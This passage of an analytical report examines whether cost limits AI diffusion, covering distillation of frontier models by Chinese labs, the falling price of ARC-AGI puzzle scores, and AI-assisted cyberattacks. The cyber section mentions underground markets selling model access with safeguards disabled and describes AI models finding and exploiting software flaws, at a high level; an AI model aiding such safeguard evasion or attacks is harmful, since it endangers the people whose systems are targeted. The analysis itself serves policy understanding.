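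| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability in science. On GPQA, a science test where guessing scores 25%, R1 was 46.5 points above chance and the smallest student 8.8. Part of the student's MATH score comes from its base model, because DeepSeek built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics.

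DeepSeek also tried a more laborious method, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled model of the same size, which was trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning.

A cheaper example appeared within two weeks. Researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere built s1 by fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. They had chosen the questions from 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which costs roughly $20 at $3 an hour.

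s1 solved 17 of that year's 30 AIME questions (56.7%), while the Qwen model it started from solved 8 (26.7%). OpenAI's first public reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 44.6%. Part of the gain over Qwen came from making s1 think for longer when it tried to stop. On GPQA, s1 scored 59.6%, well behind o1-preview's 73.3%.

News reports about a reasoning model for under $50 left out what came before the last 26 minutes. Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which for this one means

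6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so they probably showed Qwen how to use what it already knew. Training on all 59,000 questions took 394 chip-hours and gave no clear improvement, which fits this explanation. So the $20 paid for adding one skill to a model that was already strong.

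### How much compute a follower saves

Companies that hope to rival the leaders need capabilities beyond mathematics. In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. It tentatively concluded that distillation probably reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten.

The estimated compute savings from distillation vary widely by test. Without it, the Qwen models would have needed several times more pre-training compute to reach the same scores on GPQA, and orders of magnitude more to reach the same scores on MATH. Epoch AI therefore also looked at models that do well on many tests at once. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several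 times smaller than the models they come from and only slightly worse. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Fewer tokens and fewer parameters are different savings, and neither converts directly into compute, so "several-fold" is a judgement rather than a measurement. Epoch AI adds four caveats. A student model can be too small to reproduce the teacher's knowledge, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and the mini models are often worse at recalling facts. The leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. A model that has to reason in many different settings usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

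### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, a political dispute arose over how much distillation had contributed to particular Chinese models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post of 23 February, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese developers. By this account, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, which focused on programming and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, which covered a wider range that included operating a computer and interpreting images, and DeepSeek had about 150,000. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it said all three had violated its terms of service.

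Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. At Fable's price, those tokens would cost $5 million, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions but described its evidence only in general terms. It competes with the three companies and supports the export controls that limit their access to chips. In the same post, it argued that their rapid progress had made the controls look less effective than they are.

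The White House made a more specific accusation on 22 July, a week after Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that officials "have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). He did not say what the information was. According to Stan's *White House* (2026), Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. So even by the government's account, distillation did not remove Moonshot's need for a lot of computing.

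A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he joked in a post quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the "extremely short interval" between releases and said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

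Moonshot didn't have time to build K3 mainly from Fable's public output, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and nobody pre-trains a model of that size in two weeks. But two weeks is long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, which took less than half an hour for s1. The timing also doesn't affect Anthropic's allegation in February that Moonshot had used older versions of Claude.

The day before Kratsios's post, Moonshot denied that K3 was a copy. 李 (Li, 2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, credited new network designs and a more efficient training algorithm. Li adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled" and placed it at least four months behind the best closed models, and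 more likely six. He judged it closer to them in post-training than in pre-training. Distillation would produce that pattern, since it mainly affects post-training, but so would a shortage of chips for pre-training.

American companies also train on the output of Chinese models. According to Fortune, the US start-up Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its model Inkling. The Chinese ministry cited this kind of practice as evidence of a double standard.

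### Sanctions, bills and blocked accounts

The Trump administration did not want to ban distillation outright. Kratsios called its legitimate use to make smaller models vital to open innovation, and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions "on the table" for such copying, along with a place on the Entity List, which would cut a company off from US technology unless the supplier had a licence. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October.

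Congress had several proposals before it that autumn. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and called for Entity List sanctions on the laboratories involved. Zhou describes two measures aimed at the distilled models. A House bill of 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese companies, or models that others substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Depending on how officials read "substantially", that could cover an American model trained partly on Kimi's output.

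Anthropic acted before Congress did. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), a post of 12 October, it estimated from early evidence that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. It put much of its effort into protecting Claude's reasoning, the part of the output that a student model learns most from. Xu (许, 2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student model that saw only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The distillers had been paying customers, so Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away.

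Such safeguards appear to slow followers down. China's Z.ai had planned to release its next leading model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but missed that date partly because of better defences against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Distillation is still widespread, however. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

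### What a follower can buy

The argument that a rival must spend as much as the first developer was bypassed for competition mathematics in January 2025, when s1, with seven chip-hours of fine-tuning, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME less than five months after o1-preview's release. For the whole range of a leading model's abilities, the argument has held up to December 2026. Followers who distill probably use several times less compute, but they still have to pre-train or obtain a strong base model, and K3 remained months behind.

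Distillation cheaply transfers style, instruction-following and performance on narrow tasks from one model to another. It also works cheaply for step-by-step reasoning on problems with checkable answers, provided the student's base model already has the necessary knowledge. Broad factual knowledge transfers poorly, particularly to small models.

Long, multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer or working on a large software project, are somewhere in between. Anthropic's test suggests that a teacher's reasoning helps a student with programming. But a student that learns only from a teacher's work sees only the situations the teacher got into, so when it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no example of how to recover. Reinforcement learning lets the student practice recovering, because it acts for itself.

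A follower can buy help with this stage too. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers use leading models to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. The follower still has to build the environments in which its model practises and supply the chips to run its attempts.

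## OpenAI's o3: a capability too expensive to use

A company that obtains a strong model, by distillation or otherwise, still has to pay for every answer. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that solved puzzles on which earlier language models had mostly failed. At its best setting, each puzzle cost an estimated several thousand dollars, while most people could have solved it for a few dollars. The third version of the cost argument is that the capability exists but an answer costs more than it is worth.

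### How a puzzle came to cost thousands of dollars

The puzzles belong to ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has two guesses to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

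The cost of running a model on a puzzle has three parts:

cost per puzzle = attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

An ordinary chatbot makes one attempt and writes little more than its answer. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, in which it tries ideas, checks them and backtracks, and the user pays for every token. A developer can also run the model on the same problem many times and pick one answer from the results. Both methods tend to raise the score, but they also cost more.

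ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the benchmark, tested o3 at two settings on 100 puzzles that it had not published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results, with prices that ARC Prize last updated in December 2025:

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
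| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

At both settings, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the difference in cost came entirely from the number of attempts. OpenAI did not explain how o3 turned 1,024 attempts into an answer. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while a second model evaluated them, a little like AlphaZero's search before each move.

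The extra attempts multiplied the cost by about 170 but only cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If those two points lie on a power law, cost rises with nearly the eighth power of the factor by which the failure rate falls. This is close to the seventh power implied by CSET's figures for AI-written programs.

### Three estimates of the price

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so the cost per puzzle was always an estimate. Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) that ARC Prize at first published only the low-compute cost, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize also said the high setting used about 172 times as much compute, which implies a cost of about $1.15 million. For the 100 unpublished puzzles, the first estimate at high compute was about $3,400 each.

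In March 2025 ARC Prize decided that o1-pro, the most expensive model on the market, was a better guide to o3's price. The resulting estimate was $30,000 per puzzle, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. The estimate fell to $4,560 in December 2025, when ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which OpenAI had since put on sale.

All three estimates use the same number of tokens, 57 million per puzzle, but they correspond to prices of roughly $60, more than $500 and then $80 per million tokens. The calculated fall in cost since 2024 can therefore differ by a factor of nearly nine, depending on which estimate it starts from. Even the final estimate is not what anyone paid, because OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested.

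ARC Prize had also paid people to solve the puzzles, at roughly $5 each. By the final estimate, o3 cost five times that much per puzzle at low compute and 900 times that much at high compute.

*OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, a TechCrunch report republished by the news site BusinessGhana, said that, given the cost, o3's results "now look slightly less impressive than they did initially". ARC Prize left the high-compute score off its leaderboard, which shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. In online discussions, some people doubted that a result costing $1 million would soon be cheap, since GPT-4 had not become 1,000 times cheaper within five months. Others replied that OpenAI had shown o3 unusually early, before making it cheap enough to sell.

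ARC Prize took the second view from the start. In its announcement, it conceded that o3 "wouldn't quite be economical yet", but predicted that "cost-performance will likely improve quite dramatically over the next few months and years". It advised readers to plan for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon.

### From $4,560 to two cents

For most of 2025, no model on sale matched o3's December 2024 score. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing per answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) puts its best official score at 53%, counting seven unanswered puzzles as wrong. At its highest setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. In August, GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. That was far cheaper than the December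 version of o3, but the score was still lower.

Later models matched both of o3's scores. All prices below are for ARC-AGI-1. "o3-preview" is ARC Prize's later name for the version of o3 it tested in December 2024.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
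| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44, unconfirmed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Reaching the lower score became cheaper than human work within 11 months. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at practically the same score as o3-preview's low setting, for about a fiftieth of the price. Its figure for Deep Think, a slower mode of the same model, is only presumed.

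It took 14 months for a model to beat o3's higher score for less than a person costs. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro beat the score at $11.64 per task, still more than twice the cost of a person. ARC Prize, in a post that Willison quotes, called this a 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, according to ARC Prize's figures in thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

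By July 2026 the price was too low to matter to almost anyone. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports a score of 89.0% at two cents a puzzle, about 230,000 times less than o3-preview cost at high compute. In August Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a powerful laptop, matched o3-preview's high-compute score of 87.5%.

The factor of 230,000 exaggerates how fast AI is getting cheaper, because it starts from a setting at which OpenAI spent 170 times as much as at the low setting to score 12 points higher. From the low setting's $26, the price still fell by a factor of 1,300 in 19 months, or more than 80 a year, and the score rose as well.

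Most of the saving came from using fewer tokens. At the $80 per million tokens assumed for o3-preview, GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 would buy about 146,000 tokens, whereas o3-preview used 57 million. OpenAI's Pro models are its most expensive, so a much lower price per token probably doesn't explain the saving. Much of o3-preview's searching may have been unnecessary. Chollet and colleagues describe one puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000.

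### What weakens the comparison

ARC Prize ran all these tests on the same kind of unpublished puzzles, but the models had been trained differently. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. It did not train the released o3 on them directly, which may account for part of the drop to 53%. The $26 and $4,560 were therefore the costs of running a model already trained on the benchmark's public puzzles.

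Later models may have trained on more ARC data. When ARC Prize tested Deep Think, it supplied the grids as plain numbers and did not mention the benchmark or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that newer models have been trained on a lot of ARC data and that this helps them, though they cannot measure by how much. The unpublished puzzles are similar enough to the public ones that training on the public ones can help a model solve them, even if it was never trained on their answers. ARC Prize also has to send its puzzles to the companies' servers during testing, so some could have leaked.

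The price of solving a puzzle may thus have fallen faster than the price of the general reasoning that the puzzles are supposed to measure. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of small games with unexplained rules, support this. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a September 2026 version of DeepSeek's Flash, a cheap model, at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, close to GPT-6's 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the same DeepSeek model scored 3.3% and GPT-6 scored 99.95%.

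The cost of high scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025, has followed a similar course. In late 2025 the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having it revise its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for $0.04 a puzzle. But ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, so the same doubts about practice apply.

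### Ord and Denain on whether the cost will last

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued more generally that inference costs will hold AI back. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. Jean-Stanislas Denain describes and answers this argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Ord first argues that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model make good use of longer outputs. A developer who pays for more of this training therefore gets the benefit only if users then pay for more tokens. The developer pays for training once, and millions of users can share that cost, but somebody has to pay for inference each time the model is used. A shift from larger models towards longer reasoning thus moves spending from training to inference, which each user pays for separately.

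Second, Ord argues that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half that for inference, so matching the gain from inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more training. Ord concludes that the growth in computing behind recent progress will weaken, and that what remains will be expensive for users.

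Denain agrees that more inference often improves a model's results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning does, and that hard tasks tend to need more steps. But he doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and the charts had only a few points. The figure is also sensitive to rounding, and would be about 4,300 if the scores above were exact. Denain adds that a better training algorithm can change the slope, and cites a much smaller-scale study in which one method's slope was more than twice another's.

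Denain's main objection is that Ord compared models that were each the best available when they came out, which cannot show how much cheaper a given ability becomes afterwards. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability level falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. Smaller models catch up with larger ones, partly through distillation. Developers also find ways to produce each token with less computation, train models to reason more concisely, and buy better chips.

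He gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of three rather than nine. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year, which is the bottom of Denain's range.

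To illustrate the top of the range, Denain imagines that the first AI able to perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so at a cost of $50,000. If costs fall tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the rate in his FrontierMath example, it would still cost about $2,000 after two years. Whether that is cheap depends on what a programmer would charge. Denain credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that even the initial price should be compared with the cost of human labour.

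Denain acknowledges that the limits of distillation might slow the decline. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks, so measured costs may also fall faster than the cost of real work.

### A fixed score and the newest one

o3's puzzle-solving was too expensive to use in December 2024, but the ARC-AGI-1 prices since then fit Denain's side of the argument. With the human price of $5 as the budget, and prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the time-to-budget formula gives a wait of 9 to 12 months for o3-preview's lower score. The actual wait was at most 11 months. For the higher score, the formula gives three to just over four years, but that score came within budget after only 14 months, in February 2026.

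Even a 14-month barrier can matter, because whoever could afford the initial price had the capability more than a year before everyone else. That head start was worth nothing on the puzzles, but a company might pay $50,000 for software that its competitors won't have until the following year.

Ord's argument is stronger for the newest capabilities. In September 2026, 21 months after o3, the best system again cost more than a person. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost at about $19,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so $19,000 would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games. Chollet and colleagues had planned only hundreds of games for the whole benchmark.

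Cost relative to score also fell sharply on the newer test, ARC-AGI-3. A few months before Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 held the record with a score of about 1.5% at a cost of about $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra then achieved an almost perfect score for twice as much.

Astra's results also complicate Ord's first step, because more reasoning did not always cost more. Astra scored 35.2% for about $50,000 with its reasoning switched off, and 62.7% for $26,000 at the maximum setting, presumably because it planned better and wasted fewer moves. ARC Prize then changed the software around the same model so that it kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, which raised the score at the maximum setting to 98.6% and lowered the cost to $17,000.

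The argument that the best system costs too much to run has therefore failed for both of o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-3, it held in September 2026 if the budget is set at human pay. Cheaper product lines had started to follow by the end of that month, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%.

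## Cyberattacks: a threat thought to need scarce and costly models

A high price for AI that can break into computers could protect people, because fewer attackers could afford it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations. By November the British government was reporting a rise in attacks by people using cheap AI.

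A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and still fail to produce exploits.

### Money, access or skill

Attackers may lack the money to run a strong model, the developer's permission to use it, or the skill to use it well, but only the lack of money supports a cost argument.

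Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported on 14 July that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT to open models. An expert named Walton said this was because open models required "significant technical expertise and computing resources".

The part about computing resources is true of the largest open models. At one byte per parameter, Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, as much as 35 Nvidia H100 chips have. But smaller open models need far less memory, and an attacker can also pay someone else to run a large one. Axios itself described underground markets that sell access to leading models with their safeguards disabled.

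Anthropic's claims in April were about skill and access. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company's researchers wrote that they restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could start securing the most important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available" (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). So they expected the restriction to keep attackers out only temporarily.

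The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a forecast for the years to 2027 that is close to the opposite of a cost argument. It judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and other groups the means to break into systems.

None of these statements includes a sum that an attacker could not pay. The closest thing to a price is Anthropic's reported spending on its own searches.

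### What a search with Mythos cost

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. They turned up several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a vulnerability that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A searcher has to budget for the failures too:

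expected cost = cost per run / chance that a run succeeds

If each run costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, a success costs $20,000 on average. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost roughly $10,000 and also found several vulnerabilities.

A state agency or an established criminal gang could pay that, but such groups went without Mythos because Anthropic would not sell it to them. For a lone hobbyist with $1,000, the time-to-budget formula gives a wait of 16 to 22 months if running costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

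These figures do not include the full cost of an attack. They leave out salaries and the cost of the security professionals Anthropic hired to check the results, and they mostly cover finding flaws rather than exploiting them. For instance, Carlini and colleagues thought one of the FFmpeg vulnerabilities would be hard to turn into an exploit.

Mythos was also far better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous models. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to work overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning, so the model had largely replaced the skill an attacker would otherwise need.

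The US government later restricted access further. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported on 30 June that the Trump administration had shut down access to a successor, Mythos 5, then let Anthropic restore it for a limited group of approved organisations. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

### Small models that knew where to look

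The security company AISLE soon questioned whether Mythos was special. Its researcher Stanislav Fort gave small, cheap open-weight models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". All eight detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One of the eight uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described a second study with similar results.

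But Fort had first isolated the relevant code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models received hints and a description of the vulnerability. Mythos had started with a whole program and a short request to find a flaw. AISLE's test skipped the step of deciding where to look, which is most of the work in such a search.

False alarms are the other difficulty. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the small models had raised the alarm in 18 of 18 tests where the flaw was present, but also in 12 of 18 where it was not. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model with those rates would flag the right file and also

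999 × 12/18 = 666

sound ones. If an expert charged $100 to check each alarm, the checking would cost about $67,000, more than three times the whole Mythos search on OpenBSD. The rate comes from only 18 tests, and software can do some of the checking, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. It shows why the price per token says little about the price of a search. Anthropic's method included a final step in which Mythos reviewed its own reports, and when professionals examined 198 of them, they agreed exactly with its rating of severity in 89% of cases.

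Fort concluded that the advantage lies in "the system into which deep security expertise is built", not in the model. If he is right, an attacker can save money on the model but has to supply the expertise.

AISLE has better evidence than the showcase test. According to Axios, it discovered six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AISLE also cites a scoreboard from the University of California, Berkeley, that ranks it first in three of eight categories of AI-assisted discovery. It found these flaws in real software, without an answer to check against. However, AISLE sells this service, and its team are specialists. Its record shows that experts can find flaws without Mythos, but a criminal with a cheap model may not be able to.

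### How quickly open models followed

Tests of whole models better show how fast the ability spread. Moonshot released Kimi 2.5 in January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation quoted by Lawfare found Kimi competitive with the leading models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, was comparable to it in hacking ability. In AISI's tests during 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

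Five months after the Mythos announcement is September 2026, and ten months after is February 2027. AISI warned against extrapolating this way, because Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open models might not repeat on schedule.

Moonshot then provided an unusually direct measurement. On 23 October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It had also trained a version without those cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the share of tasks that each model solved on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

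| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

In 100 days, further training raised the score by 57 percentage points. Removing the material lowered it by 9.5 points, a sixth of the gain, and doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

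According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos to hack, and the ability followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. A developer that removes hacking material but keeps improving its model's programming will therefore likely remove only part of the ability. Removing more might make the model worse at programming, and few companies would want to sell such a model.

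Moonshot said it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released version scored below DeepSeek's open model and the uncut version would have scored above it. But attackers could still use DeepSeek's higher-scoring model, so the cuts took no capability away from them. The 81% is also not a permanent limit, because anyone can train the model further once Moonshot publishes the weights, which it planned to do by 4 November.

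Moonshot designed and ran this test itself, and says the model is still behind the best closed ones. The scores show that open models improved very fast over the summer and autumn, but showing that any of them matches Mythos would require testing both on the same terms.

### Have attacks increased?

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. The first data seemed to contradict this. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, which Epoch AI had published by 8 October, compared June and September polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. It found that the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident had not detectably increased since the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5.

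In September, patches were coming out at record rates, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts still had not seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws being found.

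Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attacks it had been seeing since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that people using AI agents had attacked organisations in several sectors. They combined software that security professionals use to test their clients' defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to companies' models. The agency said this made attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs.

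A third source, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), uses published reports to list attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. By mid-November, its total for 2026 was more than double the total for 2025. AI also carried out part of the attack itself more often, in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and none of 27 in 2024. But press interest in AI attacks has grown too, and only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

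| Source | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | US adults who experienced an incident | June and September 2026 | no detectable increase |
| NCSC | AI-assisted attacks | since September 2026 | "marked rise", no number |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | published reports of AI-assisted attacks | 2025; 2026 to 17 November | 80; 177 |

These results are compatible. The second poll took place in September, just as the rise in the NCSC's figures was beginning, so it could not have captured October and November. It also surveyed individuals in the United States, while the NCSC hears mainly about British organisations. When criminals break into a company, its customers may not learn of it for months, or at all.

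A poll can also miss a small change. If each poll had 1,000 respondents and a fifth of them reported an incident, a rise of less than about 3.5 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

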